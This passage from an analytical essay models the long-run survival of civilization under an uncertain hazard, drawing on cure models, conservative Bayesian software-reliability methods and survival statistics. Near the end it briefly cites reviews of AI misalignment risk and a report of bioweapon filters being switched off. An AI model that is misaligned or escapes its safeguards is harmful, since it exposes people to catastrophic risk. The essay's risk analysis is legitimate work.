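Discounting by 1/(1 + kt) is called hyperbolic discounting, and experiments have found that it fits people's choices better than an exponential curve does. With k = 1/900 per year, it is the same calibrated power law as before, 900/(900 + t), but here it results from a hazard that is constant but unknown.

Sherwood (2007) extends Sozou's reasoning from individuals to societies in *Discounting and uncertainty*. He writes that when the atomic bomb was new, reasonable estimates of the annual probability of nuclear war could have spanned orders of magnitude. The further ahead one looks under such uncertainty, the more the expected value of the future depends on the lowest risks considered possible.

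### What the prior does near zero

If only the lowest hazards matter in the end, the long-run shape of the survival curve depends on how the prior behaves near λ = 0.

Suppose first that someone gives probability π to a hazard of exactly zero. This is the mixture cure model again, and survival levels off at π.

Now suppose that the prior includes hazards as close to zero as you like but gives no probability to zero itself. Let its density near zero be c × λ^(α − 1), where c and α are positive constants. The low hazards contribute

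∫ c × λ^(α − 1) × exp(−λt) dλ

to survival. Substituting u = λt turns this into

c × t^(−α) × ∫ u^(α − 1) × exp(−u) du.

As t grows, the remaining integral approaches the constant Γ(α), so the survival probability falls in proportion to t^(−α), far more slowly than an exponential. It still tends to zero, which makes eventual catastrophe certain.

By a classical limit theorem, if the credence that the hazard is below a small level x shrinks like x^α as x goes to zero, then the probability of surviving to time t shrinks like t^(−α) as t goes to infinity, and the converse also holds. The rest of the prior affects neither the exponent nor the constant multiplying t^(−α). Finkelstein and Esaulova (2006), in *Asymptotic behavior of a general class of mixture failure rates*, similarly prove that for a broad class of survival models, under reasonable assumptions, the late failure rate of a mixed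 population depends only on the distribution of its most robust members.

Ord analyzes a uniform prior, in which every hazard between zero and some maximum K is equally likely. Survival is then (1 − exp(−Kt))/(Kt), which soon becomes almost exactly 1/(Kt). With the calibration's 10 percent risk in the first century, K is about 0.2 percent a year, and survival is 4.7 percent after 10,000 years. Sozou's exponential prior gives 8.3 percent. The two priors differ considerably at high hazards, but both have a positive, finite density at zero, which corresponds to α = 1. Long-run survival is about twice as high under the exponential prior because its density at zero is about twice as high.

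Ord shows that uncertainty about the hazard's scale can make survival follow a power law in the long run, even if the hazard grows over time in every world. This happens when the hazard rises as a power of time and the prior for its scale is uniform. For a hazard proportional to t, survival falls as 1/t². The effect disappears only when the hazard grows exponentially or faster.

Long-run survival is much less likely if someone is certain that the hazard exceeds some positive level ε. The probability of survival then eventually declines at least exponentially, whatever the rest of the prior. The same is true if safety can be lost at a constant rate. Weitzman discusses an economic counterpart in which low interest rates can last for a very long time but not forever. The lowest rate then dominates for centuries, but not in what he calls the "far-far-distant" future.

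### Two priors that agree about this century

The gamma distribution is convenient for comparing these cases because its parameter α directly controls the behavior near zero. Its density is proportional to λ^(α − 1) × exp(−βλ), and averaging over it gives

S(t) = (1 + t/β)^(−α).

Statisticians often use the gamma distribution to model hidden differences in risk between individuals. According to Finkelstein and Cha's *Heterogeneity in populations and the paradoxes of survival* (2025), the British actuary Robert Beard introduced this use in 1959. He applied it to mortality that rises exponentially with age, and the hidden differences slowed the rise in the population's death rate.

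For a 10 percent risk in the first century, β must be 900 years if α = 1 (Sozou's exponential prior) and about 54 years if α = 0.1.

| Years from now | Known constant hazard | Gamma prior, α = 1 | Gamma prior, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 percent | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| 1,000 | 35 percent | 47 percent | 74 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.003 percent | 8 percent | 59 percent |
| 1 million | effectively 0 | 0.1 percent | 37 percent |
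| 1 billion | effectively 0 | 0.00009 percent | 19 percent |

Two people with these gamma priors would agree about the chance of surviving the coming century but disagree by a factor of about 400 about the chance of surviving the next million years. They disagree because their credence shrinks at different rates as they consider lower hazards. With α = 1, a hazard below one in a million per year is a tenth as likely as a hazard below one in 100,000. With α = 0.1, it is 79 percent as likely, so someone with this prior thinks that a low hazard is probably extremely low.

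The average hazard is a poor guide to these forecasts. It is higher for α = 0.1 (0.19 percent a year) than for α = 1 (0.11 percent), but the median hazard is far lower, at about 1 in 90,000 a year compared with 1 in 1,300. This is because the α = 0.1 prior gives a small probability to very high hazards and a large probability to hazards near zero.

A hazard floor of one in a million per year acts like the background hazard in the mixture model. Under the α = 0.1 prior, it hardly affects survival over the first 10,000 years, but it lowers the probability of surviving a million years from 37 to 14 percent.

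### A rule of thumb

The probability of surviving to time T is roughly the prior probability that the hazard λ is below 1/T. This is because a world almost certainly lasts until T if its hazard is far below 1/T, and almost certainly doesn't if its hazard is far above that. The chance of survival is intermediate only when the hazard is near 1/T, and it is 37 percent when the hazard is exactly 1/T.

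We can test this on a log-uniform prior, which gives every power of ten the same credence. Suppose the hazard lies between about 2.15 percent a year and one millionth of that. This range spans six powers of ten and again gives a 10 percent risk in the first century. For a horizon of 10,000 years, the threshold is a hazard of 0.01 percent a year. The top of the range is 215 times higher, or 2.33 powers of ten. The other 3.67 powers lie below the threshold, so the rule gives a survival probability of 3.67/6, or 61 percent, compared with an exact value of 57 percent.

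| Horizon T in years | Prior probability that λ is below 1/T | Exact probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 percent | 90 percent |
| 1,000 | 78 percent | 74 percent |
| 10,000 | 61 percent | 57 percent |
| 1 million | 28 percent | 24 percent |

The rule overestimates survival by about 4 percentage points at each of these horizons. It also works for long-run survival under gamma priors with α between 0 and 1, where the exact value ends up between 89 and 100 percent of the estimate. It fails if someone is nearly certain of a particular hazard. Under the calibration's known constant hazard, the rule gives a 100 percent chance of surviving 900 years, but the true probability is 39 percent.

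The rule also shows why a hazard close to zero is practically as good as a hazard of exactly zero over a finite horizon T. Replacing a zero hazard with a positive hazard λ lowers the probability of surviving to T by at most λT, which is negligible when λT is small.

Someone who thinks a hazard of exactly zero is physically impossible can still use a mixture cure model to describe survival over the next million years. The cure fraction π then stands for credence in worlds with near-zero hazard, whether or not that hazard is exactly zero.

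### Shulman's argument about existential risk

The researcher Carl Shulman used Weitzman's result in online discussions of essays that assumed a constant risk of extinction. One essay started from a risk of 50 percent per century, which implies that the chance of surviving a million years is about one in 10^3000. Shulman called this absurd because it treats the constant hazard as certain. Any reasonable credence in a stable, low-risk future would make the chance of survival far higher.

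Shulman thinks civilization has a more than 50 percent chance of reaching a stable state of this kind, and argues that this makes its life expectancy almost as long, on a logarithmic scale, as if success were guaranteed. If the risk in that state is one in a million per century, which is roughly Shulman's guess leaving aside exotic possibilities, a civilization that reaches it would last 100 million years on average. A 50 percent chance of reaching it then gives an expected lifespan of at least 50 million years.

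Much smaller credences also have large effects. Under the calibration's constant hazard, the expected lifespan is about 950 years. Moving one percentage point of credence to a world with a risk of one in a million per century raises the expected lifespan to about a million years, but barely changes the risk in the first century, which falls from 10 to 9.9 percent. Defending a short expected lifespan would require being far more than 99 percent confident that civilization will never be that safe, the kind of confidence Shulman considers implausible.

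A reply to Shulman raised the possibility that our world is a computer simulation that someone could shut down, and compared two ways of modeling such a speculative risk. In the first, there is a 1/n chance that the risk is real, with an annual probability of 1/m if it is. In the second, the risk is definitely real, with an annual probability of 1/(mn). The two models give the same expected risk in the first year, but they are not equivalent.

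Suppose there is a one in four chance that a technology brings a 40 percent risk of catastrophe per century, and otherwise it brings none. The risk in the first century is 10 percent, the same as for a technology that definitely brings a 10 percent risk per century. But after 10,000 years, the probability of survival is 75 percent in the first case and 0.003 percent in the second. Long-run survival is likely in the first case because the technology is probably harmless, whereas a risk that certainly exists compounds every century, even if it is much smaller.

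Many estimates of existential risk don't distinguish between these cases. A forecaster who multiplies the probability that a danger is real by its severity, and reports only the product, leaves out the two separate values that a long-run forecast needs.

### An untested part of the prior

These results depend on a part of the prior that is not based on experience. A world with a hazard of one in a million per year has a 99.99 percent chance of surviving a century, and one with a hazard of one in a billion has a 99.99999 percent chance, so a century of survival is almost no evidence about which world we live in. Over 100 million years, though, the first has practically no chance of surviving and the second has a 90 percent chance. Critics can fairly object that such forecasts merely reflect their assumptions.

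The problem also arises in the economics of climate change. Weitzman finds that expected losses from climate damage can become very large if there is even an infinitesimal probability that the rate at which we discount future welfare is near zero. One can read this as a reason to take distant losses seriously, or as a warning against relying on expected values that so unlikely a case can dominate.

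The best reply is that assuming a known constant hazard also means taking a position on the untested region. It gives zero credence to every hazard except one, and no experience supports that either. Anyone who forecasts survival over 10,000 years needs a view, stated or not, on how likely the hazard is to be below about one in 10,000 per year. A prior makes this view explicit, so others can dispute it and use evidence other than survival itself, such as how well defenses work or how long institutions stay stable.

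The objection is stronger against expected lifespans than against survival probabilities. A one-in-1,000 credence in Shulman's stable state adds about 100,000 years to the expected lifespan but at most 0.1 percentage points to the probability of surviving to any given date. A high probability of long survival requires a substantial credence in very low hazards, and that credence needs an argument to support it.

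The reply gives us reason to reject confident predictions of doom, but it doesn't support any particular probability of survival. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of surviving 10,000 years from 8 to 59 percent, and we can't determine which value is right from any forecast for the coming century. Until someone finds a good reason to prefer one value, the reasonable forecast is a wide range of probabilities.

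## What years without a catastrophe can show

A record of survival makes high hazards less likely, but it provides almost no evidence about the very low hazards that matter most for long-run forecasts. Software engineers have worked out how far ahead such a record can support a prediction, because they face the same question about programs that have run for years without failing and may contain no faults.

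### Software that may have no faults

Regulators usually want catastrophic failures of critical aircraft software to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing would take far too long to confirm so low a rate. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, suggest arguing instead that the program probably has no dangerous faults. A fault-free program never fails, so the probability that a program is fault-free corresponds to the cure fraction π.

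If engineers are 90 percent confident that a program is fault-free, it has at least a 90 percent chance of never causing a crash during the fleet's lifetime. But if it does have a fault, it might fail on one flight in a hundred, which nobody would accept. So engineers also want a record of operation without failures, which makes such a high failure rate very unlikely.

The prior confidence comes from how carefully a company developed and checked the software. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) treats certification this way and proposes an experiment to test the theory. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) draws on experience with similar earlier systems.

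A civilization has no similar earlier systems to learn from. Even engineers can't be certain that their earlier products had no faults, since a fault may not have caused a failure yet. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore assign the prior confidence to a failure rate very close to zero instead of exactly zero. This hardly changes the predictions if the rate is small enough for the periods involved. In the same way, a model can use a world with near-zero hazard in place of a perfectly safe one.

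### Assuming the worst about everything else

A full Bayesian calculation also needs a prior for how often the program fails if it has faults, and engineers rarely have a good basis for one. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, introduced a method now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the most pessimistic resulting prediction.

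Strigini and Povyakalo consider a program with a known prior probability of being fault-free. After a run without failures, the most pessimistic prediction comes from assuming that a faulty program would fail at an intermediate rate, rather than the highest one. If a faulty program would fail almost immediately, even a short run without failures would show that the program has no faults. If it would almost never fail, future operation would be safe even with faults.

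For a civilization, suppose that we give 50 percent credence to a hazard of exactly zero and that n years have passed without a catastrophe. In vulnerable worlds the hazard is some unknown constant λ, and the chance of surviving n years is x = exp(−λn). The chance of surviving 2n years is then x². Given survival so far, the probability of surviving another n years is

(0.5 + 0.5x²)/(0.5 + 0.5x) = (1 + x²)/(1 + x).

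This probability equals 1 when x is 0 or 1 and is lower in between. Setting its derivative to zero gives x² + 2x − 1 = 0, so it reaches its minimum of 2√2 − 2, or about 83 percent, at x = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. So whatever the hazard in vulnerable worlds, the chance of lasting another n years is at least about 83 percent.

The bound also holds if the hazard differs between vulnerable worlds. Let x now be their average chance of surviving the first n years. The average of the squared chances is never less than the square of the average, so differences in hazard can only raise the numerator. The worst case is therefore a single hazard shared by all vulnerable worlds.

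### How far ahead the record reaches

For a horizon of r × n more years, x^(1 + r) replaces x² in the formula. The table gives the lowest possible probability of survival for three values of the prior credence in zero hazard:

| Further years, compared with the record | 10 percent prior | 50 percent prior | 90 percent prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 90 percent | 97 percent | over 99 percent |
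| As long | 48 percent | 83 percent | 97 percent |
| 10 times as long | 16 percent | 60 percent | 93 percent |
| 100 times as long | 11 percent | 52 percent | 91 percent |

At short horizons the result depends mostly on the record, so even a sceptic with a 10 percent prior gets a fairly reassuring answer. As the horizon lengthens, each column falls back to its prior.

This happens because the worst hazard depends on the horizon. When the prediction covers a period 100 times as long as the record, the vulnerable world with the worst hazard had a 95 percent chance of producing the record we see, so the record is almost no evidence against it. Yet that world has only about a 0.5 percent chance of surviving the period ahead.

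If we give no credence to zero hazard, the bound is zero at every horizon. Under this method, past survival therefore guarantees nothing about the future unless we have some other basis for believing that the hazard could be zero.

Further beliefs can raise the bound. Suppose we accept the calibration's 10 percent risk for the first century as well as the 50 percent prior. Vulnerable worlds must then have had an average 80 percent chance of surviving that century. After one century of survival, the chance of surviving a second is at least 91 percent instead of 83 percent. The bound for surviving ten more centuries is still only about 60 percent.

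Engineers can use such bounds to decide how quickly to expand the use of a new system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company introduces self-driving vehicles in stages and each safe stage supports a stronger prediction for the next. But multiplying the bounds for successive stages understates the chance of completing them all. With a 50 percent prior, a civilization has at least an 83 percent chance of completing each doubling of its safe record, and the product of ten such bounds is 15 percent. The chance of completing all ten doublings is above 50 percent. The product is too low because each bound assumes a different worst-case hazard, and a vulnerable world can't have all of them at once.

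### Confidence in perfection hardly grows

A clean record supports a prediction of survival much better than it supports the belief that the hazard is zero. In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) consider an assessor who is 50 percent confident that a program is perfect and sees a 1 percent chance that it fails more than once per 1,000 uses on average. After 100,000 successes in a row, the assessor's worst-case confidence in perfection is 50.5 percent.

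The other 49 percent of the prior covers programs that are imperfect but fail less often than one time in 1,000. In the worst case, almost all of that 49 percent lies on failure probabilities so small that 100,000 successes can't rule them out. Zhao and his coauthors consider this prior unreasonable. When they allow only smooth, single-peaked priors from a standard family of curves, the same record raises confidence in perfection to 96 percent. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about very low failure rates. Forecasts of long-run survival depend on the same untested region.

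### Years that aren't separate tests

All these results treat each period as an independent test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor doubt that the tests are independent. In one example, the assessor starts out 75 percent confident that a program's failure probability is at most one in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below one in 10,000. As successes accumulate, the worst-case confidence first rises and then falls, because a very long run of successes starts to suggest that the tests were unusually easy or that the testing equipment was missing failures.

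If the program might be fault-free, confidence levels off below certainty instead of falling. For example, with 70 percent prior confidence that the program is fault-free and 10 percent that the tests tend to succeed or fail together, it levels off at 0.7/0.8, or about 88 percent. Further successes can't raise it, because a fault-free program and perfectly correlated tests would both produce them.

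Salako and Zhao find cases in which a record with some failures gives more confidence than one with none. A single failure followed by a success rules out perfect correlation and shows that the tests can detect a failure.

The 81 years since the first nuclear weapons are not 81 independent tests. If one stable balance of power prevented nuclear war for decades, those decades mostly tested that same balance and are weaker evidence of how the world would fare under a different one.

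Failures are much harder to accommodate if the assessor has stated only a prior probability that the program has no faults. One failure proves that it has a fault, and the worst remaining possibility is a program that fails nearly every time. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the general problem and confirms that the bound then drops to zero, however many successes come before or after the failure. To avoid this, the assessor needs separate evidence that the program is very reliable even if it has faults.

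Even with such evidence, the worst-case method requires a lot of testing. In one example, the goal is 99 percent confidence that a program will handle its next 46 tasks. An assessor who considers all failure probabilities equally likely needs 4,602 tests without a failure, or 9,229 if one test fails. An assessor who commits to only a few features of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest needs 46,861 tests without a failure, or 52,320 if one fails.

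An existential catastrophe would end a civilization's record, so it can learn only from smaller failures, such as the failure of a safeguard that everyone thought infallible. Anyone whose confidence in a safe world depended on that safeguard would have to start their assessment again. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as a strength of the method, because it matches how engineers treat a supposedly fault-free product that fails. Engineers take the product out of service, look for the fault, and treat the repaired version as a new product with a new prior.

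### When the system changes

The worst-case bound assumes that the hazard in each world stays the same, but a civilization changes even when no catastrophe occurs. The bound therefore applies only to dangers that the civilization faced during the past n years.

Natural dangers come closest to meeting this condition. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) ask which constant extinction rates fit humanity's long survival. If the annual risk were above one in 870,000, the genus *Homo* would have had less than a 10 percent chance of surviving for the roughly two million years it has existed. The same calculation for the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* gives a limit of one in 87,000. For near certainty, they use a limit of one in 14,000, a rate at which the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million.

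These figures show how badly a high risk fits the record. They are not probabilities that the true risk is low, because calculating those would require a prior.

The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Our ancestors didn't face nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI, so their survival is not direct evidence about those risks. As an illustration, Snyder-Beattie and his coauthors cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. If one in 1,000 nuclear wars caused human extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes.

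For nuclear weapons, n is 81 years. With a 50 percent prior on zero hazard, the worst-case chance of avoiding a nuclear existential catastrophe is 83 percent for the next 81 years and 60 percent for the next 810. With the same prior, the worst-case chance for a technology that became dangerous three years ago is about 54 percent for the next century.

A system's record from before a change can still count as evidence if there is reason to think the change made nothing worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this to a self-driving vehicle that moves to a new environment. In its example, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the new environment is no more dangerous than the old one. After 200 clean runs in the new environment, worst-case confidence in the vehicle is 84 percent. Adding 1,000 clean runs from the old environment raises it to only 90 percent,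 and further old runs add very little.

The premise that nothing has become worse is especially doubtful for AI, because developers deliberately make each generation of systems more capable. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the AI company Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its current models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that rating for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess in October was that the rating was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training.

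Years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence about more capable systems if the systems in use during those years couldn't have caused one.

There are already signs of change. Anthropic had rated the same risk as very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company lists a sudden change in capabilities with scale among the limitations of its assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

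### Only survivors can look back

An extinct civilization cannot examine its own past, so every civilization that does so finds that it survived. A record of survival can still be informative, because vulnerable civilizations are less likely to survive. The formula for the probability that a civilization is safe, given that it has survived, already takes this into account.

Selection is a bigger problem if observers take a long time to appear. If a species had to exist for 200,000 years before it could do science, all its scientists would find at least 200,000 years of survival behind them, even if nearly every such species died out earlier. Snyder-Beattie and his coauthors test four models of this waiting time.

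In the first model, the ability to do science arises by chance at a constant rate. Even if it takes billions of years to arise on average, the limits on natural risk increase by less than a factor of two. If the extinction rate were high, the few species that became scientific would have done so unusually early and would find a short record of survival. A long record is therefore still evidence of a low extinction rate.

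The second model uses a rate that rises over time, and the third uses a sequence of several steps. Both produce a large bias only if early science is almost impossible. In the fourth, science takes a fixed time, so survival up to that point carries no information. Snyder-Beattie and his coauthors find a fixed time implausible, partly because some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

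They also compare their limits with the extinction rates of other species, whose survival has little effect on whether humans exist to study them. The highest rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for each species. That is slightly above their tightest limit for humans but far below their other limits. No such comparison is possible for nuclear weapons or AI, since no other species has built them.

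The waiting time matters less for recent dangers, because people could already do science in 1945. Even in the fixed-time model, the years after observers appear count fully as evidence.

The case is harder if the universe has a great many civilizations and all of them face the same danger. Some would survive even a high hazard, and every survivor would see no catastrophe in its past. Whether survivors should treat that record as evidence of a low hazard depends on disputed principles for reasoning from one's own existence. If they should ignore it completely, a 50 percent prior guarantees only a 50 percent chance of surviving any future period. For a period as long as the record, that is well below the 83 percent guaranteed when the record counts as evidence. For a period 100 times as long, the drop is only from 52 percent.

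## Why data struggle to tell a cure from a long delay

A civilization's own record contains no existential catastrophes, so it can show only how long the civilization has survived. Doctors have far better data because they can follow thousands of patients and count relapses as well as survivors. Even so, they often can't tell whether patients who are still well have been cured or will relapse later.

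Statisticians call a patient censored if observation ends before the event happens. For a patient who is well when a five-year study ends, the data show only that any relapse will come after year five. If 60 percent of patients reach year five without relapsing, all of them may be cured, or a quarter of them may relapse in year eight. The cure fraction is identifiable if enough data of the same kind would determine it. Identifying it requires either follow-up long enough for nearly all vulnerable patients to have relapsed, or an assumption about how their relapses are spread over time.

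### Two curves that agree for a century

Suppose we could observe a great many civilizations for 100 years, and 10 percent of them suffered a catastrophe in that time. In one model, 80 percent are safe forever and the rest have a half-life of 100 years, as in the earlier mixture example. In the other, no civilization is safe. Each has its own constant hazard, and the hazards follow a gamma distribution that makes the overall probability of survival

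S(t) = (1 + t/124)^(−0.178),

which tends to zero.

| Years from now | 80 percent safe | None safe |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 96.8 percent | 96.8 percent |
| 50 | 94.1 percent | 94.1 percent |
| 75 | 91.9 percent | 91.9 percent |
| 100 | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| 1,000 | 80 percent | 68 percent |
| 10,000 | 80 percent | 46 percent |
| 1 million | 80 percent | 20 percent |

The curves differ by at most 0.05 percentage points during the first century. Even a complete record of 100,000 civilizations over that century would typically favor the true model by odds of only about 3 to 1.

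The match can also be exact. If the supposedly safe 80 percent were all certain to fail, but only after year 100, the curve for the first century would be identical to the mixture's, and observing more civilizations during that century would not reveal the difference. The curves would eventually separate, though possibly only after centuries, whereas a mixture model and its equivalent defective distribution agree at every date.

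### Assuming a shape

*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. The first is a property of the model's formula, and holds if a survival curve known for all time can be split into cured and uncured parts in only one way. Hanin and Huang showed that the split is unique if the uncured group's failure times follow a Weibull, gamma, lognormal or log-logistic distribution. The second depends on whether the data from a study of limited length are enough to determine the split.

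If we assume a shape for the hazard in vulnerable worlds, we can estimate the cure fraction before the survival curve reaches its plateau. In the mixture example, 0.139 percent of all civilizations fail per year at the start, and half as many after a century. If the hazard in vulnerable worlds is constant, the number of vulnerable worlds must also halve every century, which implies a hazard of 0.693 percent a year. Dividing 0.139 by 0.693 shows that 20 percent of worlds were vulnerable at the start, so the cure fraction is 80 percent.

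But the same calculation gives a cure fraction of about 79 percent for the model with no safe civilizations, where the true figure is zero. It attributes the slowdown in failures to the vulnerable group running out, but in that model failures slow because the most dangerous civilizations fail first and leave the less dangerous ones. The failures in the first century look almost the same in both cases.

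### Has the study lasted long enough?

If we assume no particular shape for the survival curve, the natural estimate of the cure fraction is the height at which the observed curve ends. In the 1990s, the statisticians Maller and Zhou showed that this estimate converges on the true value only if the study can outlast the latest time a vulnerable patient might fail. If the study is shorter, the estimate is too high.

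Their test of this condition uses each patient's time of relapse or last contact. It compares the relapse-free gap between the last relapse and the end of the study with an equally long window just before the last relapse. If that window contains many relapses, there are probably no vulnerable patients left.

The *Tutorial* works through an example with 261 leukemia patients. The last event came at 1,679 days and the longest follow-up was 2,659 days, a gap of 980 days. The 980 days before that gap contain 19 events. A refined version of the test requires at least ten, so the follow-up counts as sufficient. The survival curve ends at 32.7 percent, and a Weibull mixture cure model fitted to the same data gives an estimated cure fraction of 32.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 26.6 to 38.3 percent).

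The *Tutorial* also applies RECeUS, a method that compares several fitted models, with and without a cured group, to assess whether a cure model is appropriate. If a cure model fits best, RECeUS requires a cure fraction above 2.5 percent. It also divides the uncured group's estimated survival at the end of the study by overall survival, and requires the result to be below 5 percent. For the leukemia patients, this ratio is 0.6 percent. But the *Tutorial* puts clinical judgment before either calculation, because a cure must first be medically plausible.

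Maller and Zhou's condition can be met only if there is a time after which no vulnerable patient can fail. Exponential and Weibull distributions have no such time, so no finite study meets the condition under them. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2024) refines the test to address this weakness. In its simulations with such distributions, however, even the refined test wrongly accepts follow-up as sufficient far more often than its nominal error rate of 5 percent.

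The original test's result can also change from "sufficient" to "insufficient" as a study gets longer, although a longer study can't really be less adequate than a shorter one. This can happen because a single late relapse shortens the final gap, and with it the window in which the test counts earlier relapses.

### Close enough to the plateau

Yuen and Musta relax the condition, calling follow-up practically sufficient if fewer than, say, 1 percent of vulnerable patients would fail after the study ends. In the calibrated mixture, where vulnerable civilizations have a half-life of 100 years, follow-up would have to last about 660 years to meet this standard. It would have to last over 2,000 years with a half-life of 311 years and a cure fraction of 50 percent, a combination that also gives a 10 percent risk in the first century.

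The test uses the data, the tolerance, and a date by which practically all failures will have happened. Suppose more than 1 percent of the vulnerable group had yet to fail when the study ended, and all of them would fail within the next ten years. If failures become rarer over time, the failure rate at the end of the study would have to be at least 0.1 percent of the vulnerable group per year. An observed rate clearly below that would show that fewer than 1 percent remained.

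This reasoning assumes that any remaining failures would happen within ten years. If they could be spread over 1,000 years, the observed rate would have to be a hundred times lower to give the same reassurance. Yuen and Musta advise choosing a late date when in doubt and checking whether the conclusion changes. Doctors can base the date on experience with earlier patients.

In one group of breast cancer patients, the last relapse or death came at 80 months, and the survival curve then stayed flat until month 171. Yuen and Musta assumed that almost no relapses or deaths would occur after 20 years, and checked whether the test would have found the follow-up sufficient if the study had ended earlier. The result was still "insufficient" at 130 months but "sufficient" at 150. Here the test required a flat stretch almost as long as the period with relapses.

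Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of rare, very large observations, can be used to estimate the cure fraction from a study that is too short. These estimators use the last part of the observed curve to project a plateau below the level it has reached. Suppose that 8 percent of patients relapse between 2.5 and 5 years, 4 percent relapse between 5 and 10 years, and 60 percent are still well at year 10. If relapses keep halving each time the elapsed time doubles, another 2 percent of patients will relapse by year 20, 1 percent more by year 40, and so on. These later relapses add up to 4 percent, so the estimated cure fraction is 56 percent.

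A 2025 extension estimates the cure fraction and the shape of the tail together from the largest observations. It assumes less than a full Weibull model, but it still assumes that the pattern at the end of the study continues. During the first ten years, a group of patients who will all relapse after 30 years would look the same as patients who are cured.

Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-Up Time*, also calculate how much longer a study needs to run. They fit a Weibull mixture cure model and test whether the observed curve ends significantly above the fitted cure fraction. If k and λ are the shape and scale for the vulnerable group, the curve comes within a distance δ of its plateau at time

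λ × (−ln(δ/(1 − π)))^(1/k).

Among 30,743 prostate cancer patients followed for up to 6.9 years, the observed survival curve ends at 82.6 percent, but the fitted cure fraction is 76.9 percent, and the test indicates that the follow-up was too short. According to the formula, the curve would come within five percentage points of the plateau after 8.8 years and within one point after 16.9 years.

These times are useful for planning a study, but they depend on a Weibull curve fitted to seven years of data staying accurate for another ten. The test also takes sufficient follow-up as its null hypothesis, so a small study can pass because it has too little data to reject it. In one set of simulations, 2.8 percent of the vulnerable group had yet to fail at the longest possible follow-up. With 500 subjects, half of them cured, the test detected insufficient follow-up only 42 percent of the time,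 even though it used the exact shape of the vulnerable group's distribution. Yuen and Musta prefer insufficient follow-up as the null hypothesis, because wrongly accepting a short study is the more serious mistake.

Follow-up can also be sufficient for a population but insufficient for some groups within it, as Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025) point out in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*. Suppose half of the vulnerable patients have a hazard of 1 per year and the other half have a hazard of 2. After four years, 0.9 percent of all vulnerable patients have yet to relapse, which meets a 1 percent tolerance, but the figure for the slower half is 1.8 percent. For a civilization, a period long enough for fast-acting dangers to appear could likewise be too short for slow ones.

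### Breast cancer after 29 years

A second group in Yuen and Musta's study consists of 1,233 patients under 60 who were diagnosed with intermediate-grade breast cancer in 1992 and followed for up to 347 months, or about 29 years. The event is death from breast cancer. In 2005, Tai and colleagues had estimated from similar data that 26.3 years of follow-up would be enough for this grade of tumor if the vulnerable patients' survival times were lognormal.

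If the records had ended after 320 months (26.7 years), Maller and Zhou's original test would have found the follow-up sufficient (p = 0.018). But the last death from breast cancer came at 341 months. With data up to month 340, the test finds the follow-up insufficient (p = 0.999), and the result is still "insufficient" at 347 months.

Yuen and Musta's own test also classifies 29 years of follow-up as insufficient at a tolerance of 1 percent. At 2.5 percent, the result depends on how late the user assumes deaths from the disease can occur, which the data can't settle. The follow-up counts as sufficient if practically all of these deaths happen within 30 years of diagnosis, and as insufficient if they may take up to 40.

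This matters little to a doctor. Almost 300 patients were still under observation near the end, so one more death would lower the survival curve by only about a third of a percent of its height. But in a forecast over thousands of years, a hazard this close to zero can make the difference between a plateau and certain failure.

Early estimates can go wrong much faster than this. The *Tutorial* describes a trial of 48 patients who had transplants of blood-forming cells. Both the survival curve and the statistical checks supported a cure model when the data were cut off at one year, but they no longer did when all 1.6 years were included. The trial had actively monitored patients only during the first year, so the reversal may partly reflect a change in reporting. Othus and colleagues analyzed six larger cancer trials at two dates each and found that early cure models could give meaningfully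 different estimates of average survival from later ones, in an unpredictable direction.

### The reliability of AI agents

AI agents provide much more data, because researchers can give them hundreds of tasks and count the failures. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and an agent's 50 percent horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Researchers can fit a survival model to these results by treating task length as time and success as survival. But the fitted values describe how an agent's success rate changes with task length, so they can't be used to estimate civilization's risk of catastrophe over time.

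Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data, which gave the k of about 0.6 that Ord reports for agents. Ord had suggested that agents have a constant hazard during a task, but changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. For people, k was about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but their k had hardly changed.

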